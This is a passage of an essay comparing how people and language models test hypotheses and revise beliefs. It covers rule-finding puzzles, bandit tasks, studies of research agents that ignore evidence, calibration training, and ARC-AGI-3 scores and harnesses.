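| 2 | Same shape, or colour for the red box | Heart key, purple box | Stays shut |
| 3–6 | | Picks up four boxes | Finds 3, 1, 4 and 2 shapes |
| 7 | Same colour | Purple key, purple box | Stays shut |
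| 8 | | Picks up the blue box | Finds 5 shapes |
| 9 | Key's number equals number of shapes | Grey key 2, pink box | Stays shut |
| 10 | Key's number equals number of shapes | Red key 1, red box | Opens |
| 11 | Key's number equals number of shapes | Grey key 2, pink box | Opens |

At step 9 the key failed even though the rule was right. GPT-5.2 kept the rule, tested it elsewhere and came back. In Chinn and Brewer's terms, it set aside an anomalous result, which was correct this time. The number rule was not among its earlier candidates, so GPT-5.2 had added to its list of explanations.

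*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) does something similar for Twenty Questions. A language model proposes up to 50 animals at the start, and the program can add more as the answers come in. The paper describes this as a departure from strict Bayesian updating.

The Box Task run should be interpreted with caution. The prompt already included each key's number and an explanation that picking up a box would reveal more, so the model had the parts of the answer. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the model's training data may have included the original study. Nearly all the rules the model proposed were simple matches of colour, shape or number, and it never suggested that the rule might change halfway through.

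Results also varied with the model. DeepSeek V3.2 never found the number rule, even with every shape visible and every key reliable. GPT-5.2 sometimes ended with a mixed rule, which was to match the number if the key has one and otherwise match the colour. That rule opens all the boxes but carries the teacher's mistake over to the next set. When the models only had to pick keys, not state a rule, they opened every box in fewer than 15 attempts if the keys were reliable and they had a full description of the boxes. As with the children, the number opened was a poor guide to who understood how the boxes worked.

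### Which objects switch on the machine

*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) provides the fairest comparison with adults. An on-screen machine lights up when certain objects are on it. The participant has to find out which of four objects matter and whether any one of those is enough (an "or" rule) or all of them must be present (an "and" rule). Earlier studies found that adults who only watch demonstrations tend to assume "or" and miss "and", while young children do better.

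An "and" rule with two causes is hard to find by testing objects one at a time, because none of the four turns on the light by itself. A better plan is to start with all four objects on the machine and take off one at a time. The light goes out only when one of the two necessary objects is missing, so five tests are enough to identify both.

The researchers recruited 306 adults. A third of them chose their own tests, with 51 people facing each kind of rule. Six language models did the same task 24 times for each rule. The table counts an attempt as a success only if both the objects and the rule were correct.

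| | "And" rule | "Or" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults choosing their own tests | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek-chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

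On the "and" rule, GPT-5 did much better than the average adult. Samiei and colleagues write that even strong models generally remain below the top human performers on this rule, but they define top performers as people who got everything right, so no model could beat them. Newer models have since replaced all six that were tested, so the study cannot support a claim that people are still better at this task.

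Its findings about people are less dated. Another third of the participants watched someone else's tests and results, and 45 per cent of those facing the "and" rule identified the right objects, compared with 69 per cent of those who chose their own tests. The remaining third proposed tests but saw the results of another person's. They did worst, at 12 per cent. Devising a good test did not help people who then saw the results of a different one, and it seems to have confused them.

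*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) uses the term "overhypothesis" for a belief about what kinds of rule are possible, such as "one cause is always enough". An overhypothesis plays much the same role as a frame in the BigTrak study. The paper cites evidence that people sometimes choose tests to learn about the kind of rule and not just about the objects in front of them. This is sensible because the next machine will have different objects but may well work the same way.

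### Guessing from a few numbers

People can also settle on a rule very quickly when the right one is already familiar. In the number game, a player sees a few numbers between 1 and 100 that belong to a hidden set and judges which others belong. Bazigaran and Sohn, in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025), compared people and language models with a Bayesian model of the task. The Bayesian model's hypotheses include mathematical rules, such as even numbers or primes, and every unbroken interval, such as 20 to 30.

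The model includes a "size principle", which favours smaller sets. If examples are drawn at random from a set with n members, each has a probability of 1/n. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 but only six powers of two from 2 to 64, so a single example, such as 8, is about eight times as probable under "powers of two" as under "even numbers". After 8 and 2, the ratio is about 69, and after a third power of two it is nearly 580. A player who sees 2, 8 and 64 may feel that they would be a strange coincidence if the set were all the even numbers, and the size principle quantifies that coincidence.

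The Bayesian model described people better than it did the language models. People moved easily between exact rules and rough similarity, and they generalised from a single example. Given 23, for instance, they might think of "numbers around 20". The language models relied more on mathematical rules and needed more examples. This is all belief update, since every candidate set is on the list from the start. The results may be better evidence of which hypotheses come readily to mind than of how anyone abandons one.

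### Slot machines that change

In the tasks so far, the hidden rule stays fixed. Bandit tasks, named after slot machines, can test what happens when it drifts. In *Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used four machines whose average payoffs drifted up and down over 300 rounds. A player has to keep playing the machine that seems best but occasionally return to the others in case one has improved.

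The human data came from an earlier laboratory study of 31 men, mostly students. Each language model played 15 times. The researchers measured regret, the points a player lost by not choosing the best machine in each round. They also fitted a formula to the choices:

P(machine k) ∝ exp( β [ Q + φS + ρR ] )

Here Q is the payoff the player should expect from machine k, S is how uncertain that estimate is, and R is 1 if the player chose the same machine last time and 0 otherwise. A positive φ means that the player seeks out machines about which little is known. (ρ in this formula measures a habit of repeating choices and has nothing to do with the stiff locks.)

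| | Points lost over 300 rounds | φ |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,509 | 0.9 |
| Gemini, reasoning version | 1,504 | −2.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 1,532 | −2.5 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 1,804 | −4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3,089 | −4.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3,248 | −5.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3,599 | −8.0 |

The models that answered without reasoning lost at least twice as many points as people did. With reasoning, two of them lost about as many as people. The negative values of φ mean that even those two avoided the machines they knew least about. If a machine's estimate is uncertain by 10 points, people treat the machine as though it gave about 9 points more, while DeepSeek-R1 treats it as though it gave about 25 points less.

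When Zhang and colleagues left the habit of repeating choices out of the formula, people's φ fell to 0.16, which is hardly distinguishable from zero, though every model's φ stayed clearly negative. The prompt also didn't mention that average payoffs would drift, and a player who assumes the machines are stable has less reason to recheck them. Every model in the study is now old, so the result is best read as a record of early 2025.

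A newer comparison, *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs*, separates choosing what evidence to gather from using that evidence. Extended reasoning greatly improved the models' use of evidence but only modestly improved their choice of what to sample. Klahr and Dunbar's students had the same weakness in choosing what to test with their RPT 1 programs. If every rule under consideration predicts a result, thinking carefully about that result doesn't help to choose between them.

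## Research agents that gather evidence and do not use it

A hidden-rule puzzle takes minutes, and most tests return a yes or a no. Research agents, which are language-model agents with scientific tools, may run for dozens of steps and receive spectra, simulation logs and error messages that they have to interpret. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran such agents more than 25,000 times and concluded that the agents carry out the steps of research but often ignore what they find.

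The runs covered eight scientific domains. Four mostly require following a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation or operating an atomic force microscope. Three require working out something hidden: the structure of a molecule, the metal ions in a solution, or the wiring of a network of resistors. The eighth, planning a chemical synthesis, falls in between. The researchers paired three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, with two simple harnesses. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and next action as one stream of text, while in structured tool calling it sends each action through a separate programming interface.

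Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the three, built a correct model of a catalyst surface in every run, but it identified the right ions in fewer than 30 per cent of runs on the hardest set of unknown solutions.

### Turning a run into a graph

To study how the agents reached their answers, Ríos-García and colleagues labelled a sample of runs, apparently 626 of them, step by step.

| Label | Meaning |
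|---|---|
| Hypothesis | A claim that the agent could later revise |
| Test | An action that seeks information |
| Evidence | What a tool returns |
| Judgement | The agent's interpretation of a result |
| Update | A new hypothesis that replaces an earlier one |
| Commitment | Holding to an answer that the evidence doesn't yet fully support |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each run in overlapping stretches of 20 messages and labelled the steps. It then went through the run again and linked them, quoting the text that justified each link. A hypothesis links to the test that checks it, the test to its result, and the result to any judgement it informs. An update appears as an arrow from one hypothesis to the next. The researchers then searched the resulting graphs for particular patterns. For example, a piece of evidence with no outgoing link counts as ignored.

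| Share of runs in which the agent… | All | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored evidence | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Never updated a belief | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Revised a hypothesis after a refutation | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

### An ester with too many hydrogens

In a clear example from the published runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule from its NMR spectrum, in which hydrogen atoms appear as groups of peaks. The size of a group shows how many hydrogens produced it, and the number of peaks in it depends on how many hydrogens are on the neighbouring atoms.

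| What the agent did | Label |
|---|---|
| Proposed that the compound was an isopropyl ester | Hypothesis |
| Simulated the spectrum of that ester | Test |
| Got a pair of peaks for six hydrogens, where the real spectrum had a pair for three | Evidence |
| Wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester" | Judgement, contradicting the hypothesis |
| Decided that the evidence as a whole still favoured the ester | Judgement |
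| Submitted the isopropyl ester | Commitment |

The agent's excuse was that simulations are approximate. That could explain a slightly misplaced peak, but not a wrong number of hydrogens, because the structure of an isopropyl group always includes six methyl hydrogens. The agent also cited a group of four peaks as key evidence for its answer. In an isopropyl group, the hydrogen on the central carbon has six equivalent neighbours and should give seven peaks. Four peaks suggest three neighbours, which agrees with the judgement the agent had just dropped.

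The standard rules for revising beliefs are called AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published them in 1985. Under these rules, a reasoner who learns something new should accept it, keep its beliefs consistent, and give up no more of its old beliefs than necessary. The agent could have followed them by dropping the ester and keeping almost everything else it had worked out. Philosophers dispute whether a reasoner should always accept new information, since instruments sometimes fail. But a chemist who doubted the simulation could have tested it on a known isopropyl compound, which the agent did not do.

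### What the percentages count

The 68 per cent figure is the share of runs in which the agent ignored at least one result, not the share of all results that agents ignored. If each run contained ten results, and each result independently had a 10 per cent chance of being ignored, about 65 per cent of runs (1 − 0.9¹⁰) would contain at least one ignored result.

Agents can reasonably ignore some of those results. The labelling instructions count every tool reply as evidence, which would include a message confirming that a file has been saved. This may be why the rate was highest, at 82 per cent, in the domains with a known procedure, where the agents did best. It was 60 per cent in the domains that call for testing hypotheses. Similarly, an agent whose first hypothesis is correct has no reason to update it, but its run still counts among the 71 per cent.

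The labels are also open to question. The instructions told the labelling model to leave out any link it was unsure of, so evidence that an agent used without saying so would look ignored. Ríos-García and colleagues illustrate ignored evidence with another published run, in which an agent retrieved 20 possible structures, including the right one. But the agent later wrote that it was looking back at the list and would focus on the methyl esters, which suggests that it used the list, even if it used it poorly.

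Three experts reviewed the labels on 25 runs and agreed with the labelling model 95.7 per cent of the time. They agreed with each other 92.6 per cent of the time. Since they approved nearly every label, most of that agreement would be expected by chance, and Cohen's kappa, a measure that subtracts chance agreement, was only 0.067. Ríos-García and colleagues reply that kappa is misleading when one answer is so common, and a measure that adjusts for this gives 0.853. Their reply is fair for the labels the experts saw. It is less reassuring about links the labelling model left out, which matter because evidence counts as ignored when a link is missing.

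The appendix also gives conflicting figures for how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised a hypothesis after refutation, with 4 per cent of runs in its introduction and 41 per cent in its table of detailed results.

Ríos-García and colleagues say that a human practitioner would adapt their reasoning to the task, but they didn't label and graph the work of chemists on the same tasks, so the human figure is unknown. People also set aside awkward results, as the students with the BigTrak toy did.

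I would put more weight on the individual runs than on the overall rates. We can see without a human baseline that the ester answer was wrong for a reason the agent had already written down. In another run, GPT-4o mistook a folder for a file, got three errors and proposed six hypotheses, but never went back to the mistake.

### The model or the harness

Ríos-García and colleagues attribute 41.4 per cent of the explained variation in success to the model and 1.5 per cent to the harness. They infer that better harnesses can't fix the agents' reasoning.

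 The first figure comes from two steps. They gave each model multiple-choice questions on the knowledge and reasoning that each domain requires, and estimated its ability θ from

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the difficulty of a question and a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. They then predicted success on the real tasks from these abilities, the task, the harness and the length of the tool descriptions. Reasoning ability accounted for the 41.4 per cent, and the domain and difficulty of the task for another 30.1 per cent.

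The scores for individual tasks make the harness look more important. Each cell gives the success rate with ReAct, then with structured tool calling.

| Task | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a surface model | 100%, 100% | 87%, 100% | 0%, 100% |
| Training a machine-learning model | 73%, 100% | 73%, 53% | 0%, 80% |
| Planning a simple synthesis | 85%, 88% | 75%, 85% | 5%, 78% |
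| Inferring a circuit | 73%, 73% | 0%, 0% | 20%, 47% |
| Identifying ions, hardest set | 28%, 22% | 0%, 0% | 2%, 2% |

Averaged over all 17 task settings, GPT-OSS-120b succeeded 4 per cent of the time with ReAct and 32 per cent with structured tool calling. The statistical model gave each harness one average effect for all three models, so it could not account for a harness working well with one model and badly with another. GPT-OSS-120b often produced replies that the harness could not read. These unreadable replies also affect the graphs, because all the labelled runs used ReAct.

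Both harnesses were deliberately simple, with no separate planner, long-term memory or second agent to check the first. The 1.5 per cent figure therefore comes from comparing two simple loops, and is weak evidence of what a more elaborate harness could do.

Ríos-García and colleagues also tested whether a good start would help. They replayed steps from an earlier successful run, with the tools running live, and let a new agent continue from there. On the machine-learning task, one or two replayed steps were enough to raise the success rate. On the tasks of identifying molecules and ions and planning syntheses, agents improved only when they inherited nearly the whole run, by which point much of the interpretation was already done.

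Replaying most of a failed run had the opposite effect. Success stayed at 40 per cent or more on the machine-learning task but fell to 12 per cent or less in the two identification domains, where agents that inherited a wrong interpretation seldom abandoned it. The night crew at Three Mile Island also held on to a wrong interpretation.

### When the evidence disappears

A graph of what an agent wrote can't establish what its answer depended on. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested that dependence directly by changing the data. They used 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in single cells and made three altered versions of each dataset. One only shuffled and renamed things, one removed the evidence for the right answer, and one reversed the evidence to favour a different answer. The agents included models released as recently as September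 2026.

For one question, agents had to name the gene that researchers used to identify a type of cell that lines blood vessels. The answer is PECAM1. When Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1 from the data, all 16 runs, across six agents, still chose it. Claude Opus 5.5 noted that the gene was missing but chose it anyway as "the only option left". When Zhang and Li instead swapped PECAM1's values with those of another gene, PAX7, 11 of the 16 runs still chose PECAM1.

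The last column below gives the share of answers that were right on the original data, changed or came with a warning when the evidence was removed, and followed the evidence when it was reversed.

| Agent | Right with data | Right without data | Followed reversed evidence | Passed all the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
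| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

When the evidence was removed, the Claude agents said in only 35 per cent of runs that the data could not settle the question, and in 84 per cent of those runs they still gave the original answer. This was partly because the format forced them to choose. When they were also given the option of answering that the data were insufficient, they chose the original answer less than half as often, and did no worse on intact data.

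Keeping the original answer after the data are reversed can also be reasonable. Suppose an agent gives PECAM1 a 0.999 probability of being the marker and PAX7 a 0.001 probability, and expects one file in a hundred to have its gene names swapped. If the data then favour PAX7, the joint probability is 0.999 × 0.01 for PECAM1 with a mislabelled file and 0.001 × 0.99 for PAX7 with a correct one. PECAM1 is still about ten times as likely, but the file is very likely mislabelled, and a careful scientist would say so. Zhang and Li report that in most runs that kept the original answer, the agent never mentioned a conflict.

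They also replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks, so the agents could no longer rely on what they remembered. Accuracy without data fell from 87 to 27 per cent. With data, the agents did about as well as before, and they followed reversed evidence in 93 per cent of runs instead of 58. So the agents could analyse the data, but when the gene names were visible, what they already knew seems to have overridden it.

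A second model checking the work did not catch this. Zhang and Li gave a judge based on Claude Opus 5.5 the official answer and a summary of each run. Only 12 per cent of the time, the judge scored an agent that followed reversed evidence above one that ignored it. When they told the judge that matching the official answer was not enough, the figure rose to 83 per cent. The judge had failed because the reversed evidence no longer supported the answer it had been given.

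### How far a result should move a belief

Agents can also give evidence too much weight. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) showed models a biological hypothesis, such as "this drug lowers the activity of this gene in these cells", followed by up to 16 results from related experiments. After each result, the model gave a probability that the hypothesis was true. The hypotheses came from published data, so the researchers knew which ones a direct experiment had supported.

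They measured each change of mind by its weight of evidence:

w = 10 log₁₀ [ odds after the result / odds before it ]

The weight of a change in belief is measured in decibans. A model that raises its confidence in a hypothesis from 50 to 80 per cent has gone from odds of 1 to odds of 4, a weight of about 6 decibans. Igoe and colleagues compared these weights with how often the hypotheses turned out to be true, and summarised the comparison in a slope, β. A β of 1 means the changes are the right size on average, and a β below 1 means they are too big.

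Every model had a β below 1, meaning it overreacted. Qwen3-30B-A3B, answering without extended reasoning, had a β of 0.13, so when it jumped from 50 to 80 per cent, it should on average have stopped at about 54. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol overreacted less than Qwen did.

Given one true and one false hypothesis, both models ranked the true one higher about three times in four. But their probabilities did not score significantly better than answering 50 per cent every time. That comparison is a little harsh, since exactly half the hypotheses were true and the models weren't told this. Telling them to start from 50 per cent improved their probabilities modestly but made their rankings worse. The finding about β doesn't have this problem, because it compares only changes that began from similar probabilities.

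Igoe and colleagues found overreaction where Zhang and Li found stubbornness, but their tasks differed in what the models already knew. Most of Zhang and Li's questions had familiar answers, whereas few models will have memorised how one particular drug affects one gene in one line of cancer cells. Igoe and colleagues also asked for a new probability after every result, which may have encouraged the models to change their estimates. In both studies the right answer was already among the options, so the models did not need to invent a new explanation, but they still failed to update their beliefs correctly.

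### Training and calculation

Ríos-García and colleagues argue that developers will have to train models on the reasoning itself. Igoe and colleagues tried a narrow version of this by training Qwen3-30B-A3B with a reward of 1 − (p − θ)², where p is the probability the model states and θ is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if not. The average reward is highest when the model states the probability that the evidence supports. The trained model, Ibis0, reached a β of 0.89.

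The improvement carried over only partly to new fields. When the researchers trained one version on two kinds of biological data and tested it on a third, it kept 26 to 70 per cent of the gain in its overall score. Its probabilities stayed sensible, but it lost much of its ability to tell which hypotheses were more likely.

Good probabilities also didn't make Ibis0 good at choosing experiments. When Igoe and colleagues asked it which experiment to look at next, it chose no better than the other models they had prompted. They then wrote a program that generated possible results for each experiment, used Ibis0 to estimate how each result would change its probabilities, and picked the experiment with the largest expected gain in information. The first experiment chosen this way yielded 0.155 bits on average, compared with at most 0.062 for any model choosing directly. Starting from 50 per cent,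 those gains would raise certainty to about 73 and 65 per cent respectively. The program mattered a good deal, but it depended on a model with reliable probabilities.

### An automated research intern

In September, OpenAI (2026) announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and choose the priorities.

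This claim is compatible with most of the criticism. Well-defined tasks resemble the procedures that even the older agents often completed, and the people directing the work can notice when a result doesn't fit. But OpenAI made the measurements itself, and a count of completed tasks can't show whether the agents' conclusions followed from their evidence.

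## Games with no instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of machine intelligence, launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small computer games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the objects on the screen are and what counts as winning. Players therefore start with less information than Wason's participants, who knew they were looking for a rule about numbers, or the SAIL-ON agents, which could already play a game before its rules changed.

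The best language model scored 0.5 per cent at release. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on how much of its earlier reasoning it could keep during the test.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use up to five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine new rules with earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so players can draw only on basic ideas, for example that objects persist, things fall and some objects pursue goals. The original prompt given to a model contained little more than "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

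Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize keeps the rest private and bases its official scores for commercial models on 55 of them.

### A container of paint

In the public game cd82, one key turns a container and another pours paint from it. The playthrough below is invented and simplified, but GPT-5.5 started with nearly the same wrong theory in a real run.

| Move | Theory | Prediction | Result |
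|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Key 3 | None yet | None | The container turns |
| 2. Key 5 | None yet | None | Paint covers one side of a canvas |
| 3. Key 5 | Paint spreads until it fills the canvas | The painted area grows | Nothing changes |
| 4. Key 3 | The container paints the side it faces | The container turns | The container turns |
| 5. Key 5 | The container paints the side it faces | A different side changes colour | A different side changes colour |

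The third move contradicts the player's first theory, so the player needs another. An empty container would also explain why nothing changed, but the fifth move rules that out. The player still doesn't know the goal, which turns out to be to make the canvas match a small picture in the top left corner by turning the container and pouring.

Eight of the 11 people who tried the game cd82 finished all six levels, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus had identified by its fourth step that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that the other poured paint, but never combined the two facts into a plan.

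### Counting moves against people

ARC Prize paid members of the public $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session in San Francisco, plus $5 for each game they solved. About ten people tried each game. Each person had one attempt of up to 30 minutes, but could restart the current level at any time. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says that people and models received the same information.

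For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by how few actions they took. The baseline is the middle person's count, or the slower of the middle two if the number of people is even. A program's score for level l depends on this baseline, h, and its own number of actions, a:

S(l) = min( 1.15, (h / a)² )

A program that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit, and an unfinished level scores zero. Thinking and calculation don't count as actions. The formula in the April revision of the paper applies the 1.15 cap before squaring, which would allow a score of 1.32, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give the maximum score as 1.15.

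The score for a game with n levels, of which the program completes the first k, weights each level by its number:

E = min( (1 + … + k) / (1 + … + n), Σ l × S(l) / (1 + … + n) )

The first term stops very efficient play on early levels from making up for later levels that the program never finished. The total score is the average over all the games. Suppose a program gets through four levels of a six-level game:

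| Level | Baseline | Program's actions | Level score | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 40 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 50 | Not reached | 0 | 0 |

The weights add up to 21, so the game score is 6.46/21, or 30.8 per cent. The cap for four levels is 10/21, or 47.6 per cent, and has no effect here.

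ARC Prize also stops a program that uses five times the baseline number of actions on a level. The paper calls the effect on scores negligible, since a solution that slow would earn at most 4 per cent of the credit for that level. But a program stopped on level 2 never reaches the later levels, which carry most of the weight in the score.

ARC Prize often says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games. This means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. ARC Prize dropped or revised any game that fewer than two people solved. On the public games, 145 of 342 human attempts, or 42 per cent, reached the end. OpenAI estimates from the game records that the average tester would score 48 per cent.

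A pseudonymous critic, momom2, called the contrast between people and machines "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had adjusted the measure until it produced the result the organisation wanted. The scoring does make weak play look weaker. A program that finished only the first level of every six-level game, using three times as many actions as people, would score about 0.5 per cent. That is still far below 48 per cent.

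### Winning with the wrong theory

ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays of games played by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent respectively. Coding agents compared the models' stated reasoning with a written solution to each game, and a person checked the findings. GPT-5.5's reasoning came from a special test mode, because the standard test did not return it.

In the clearest case, the first level of a game called ka59 was easy enough that Opus finished it in 37 actions despite wrongly believing that a click teleported the character it controlled. The second level required the player to push objects and match shapes. Opus kept its theory, decided it had to click each target to fill it, and never recovered. Winning the first level had not tested the theory, because the correct theory also predicted a win. Wason's participants were misled in the same way when they proposed only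 triples that fitted their rule.

People found ka59 hard too. Five of the ten who tried it completed no more than one level.

In other runs, the models lost a correct idea. In a game called cn04, Opus discovered by step 23 that it should rotate a shape and then place it. By step 60 it had moved to a different theory, that changes along the top row showed its progress. In ar25, a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 described the mirror effect correctly but kept comparing the game to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. ARC Prize concluded that Opus tended to settle on a theory too soon, while GPT-5.5 had trouble settling on one.

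### From 0.5 to 62.7 per cent

ARC-AGI-3 originally used the second-best person on each level as its baseline. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the best model at release, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37 per cent against that baseline. ARC Prize then moved the baseline to the median, partly because an unlucky early choice could stop a player from matching an exceptional run. That change put Claude Opus 4.6 first, with 0.50 per cent.

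| Model | When, in 2026 | Official score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | By June | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |

These scores are not perfectly comparable. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a new prompt that explicitly invited models to carry notes from one move to the next. The foundation did not retest the six earlier models, because that would have cost about $40,000. The later jumps came after this change, so the new prompt can't explain them.

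ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) credits the model with strong logical reasoning and says it finished five public games that no model had beaten before. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests another possible cause, which is that Anthropic may have trained the model on similar puzzles. It could have done so without seeing the private ones, because it developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public.

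Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. On a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it must have recognised the type of puzzle. On another puzzle, whose rules combined in a more unusual way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. These results give some support to the idea that Opus 5 was trained on this genre, but they can't show what Anthropic did.

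### What the second harness keeps

ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra two official scores on the day of its launch. The first came from the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The second, 99.9 per cent, came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features built by the model's developer.

OpenAI had argued for such features in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems with the official test. The test discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving only the record of moves and brief notes. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the limit allows about 42 grids, but some runs ARC Prize analysed lasted more than 200 steps.

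OpenAI kept the private reasoning and replaced deletion with "compaction", in which the model summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. Sol also produced a sixth as much text.

A model that still has its note "click each target" but has lost the reasoning behind it may be less likely to revise the idea. ARC Prize's replays accurately show how the models played, but the harness may have caused some of the earlier failures to drop a wrong idea.

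ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. These are four of the six:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 62.7 with the Standard harness and 99.9 under different test conditions, so the gap between those scores doesn't show progress over time. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 with Sol's 7.8, which came from the Standard harness. With that harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7.

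The adapter doesn't contain advice about the games. Some other harnesses do, and the paper reports that this advice can transfer badly. On a version of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent with a harness from Duke University and zero without it. On another game, it scored zero both with and without the harness. ARC Prize released a program that scores 100 per cent on the public games by replaying people's moves.

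### Three readings of 99.9 per cent

OpenAI says in *GPT-6 Astra* that its model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, meaning that the test has no room left to measure improvement. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying at the launch that people may look back on Astra as the point when artificial general intelligence (AGI) was created.

ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI. Before launch, it expected that programs might solve the games but need far more exploration than people. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize now reports scores from both harnesses and labels them separately.

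Critics quoted by Live Science object that Astra's score of 99.9 depends on a proprietary harness that rival developers can't use. This is a good reason not to compare it with Opus 5's 30.16, which came from the Standard harness and is the better kind of score for comparing different developers' models. The objection is weaker when Astra is compared with people. The proprietary harness seems fairer for that comparison because it lets Astra keep its reasoning from earlier moves, as people do.

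The comparison with people has other weaknesses. People earned $5 for solving a game and nothing for saving actions, so they had little reason to stop and think before trying something. The score also doesn't include cost. Astra's run at maximum effort on the Standard harness cost about $475 a game, while a person cost about $13 before bonuses.

It is also unclear how much of the original gap came from reasoning. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt the logic of five public games as short strings of text and did not reproduce people's advantage in the number of steps. Five games is a small sample, and the copies were inexact because some of the puzzles are spatial, but the result suggests that the grids themselves made the games harder for models.

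*VISTA*, published in October 2026 after Astra's launch, tests a visual harness with Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games. These games are easier than the private ones, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Astra's.

### New rules, and free mistakes

Astra's replays contain better evidence of model revision than its scores do. In one test, ARC Prize let it write and run code while it played tu93, a maze game with guards. Astra began with a program for finding its way through the maze. It then added programs for combat and for patrolling guards, and another to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. Nobody had given Astra patrols as a possibility to consider, whereas HYDRA could adjust only quantities that its designers had chosen.

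It is harder to tell whether Astra still fails to abandon false theories. ARC Prize's account describes Astra's successes but includes nothing comparable to the review of 160 replays. Astra lost more than a third of the available score on the Standard harness, and the published figures don't separate losses due to wrong theories from losses due to forgotten ones.

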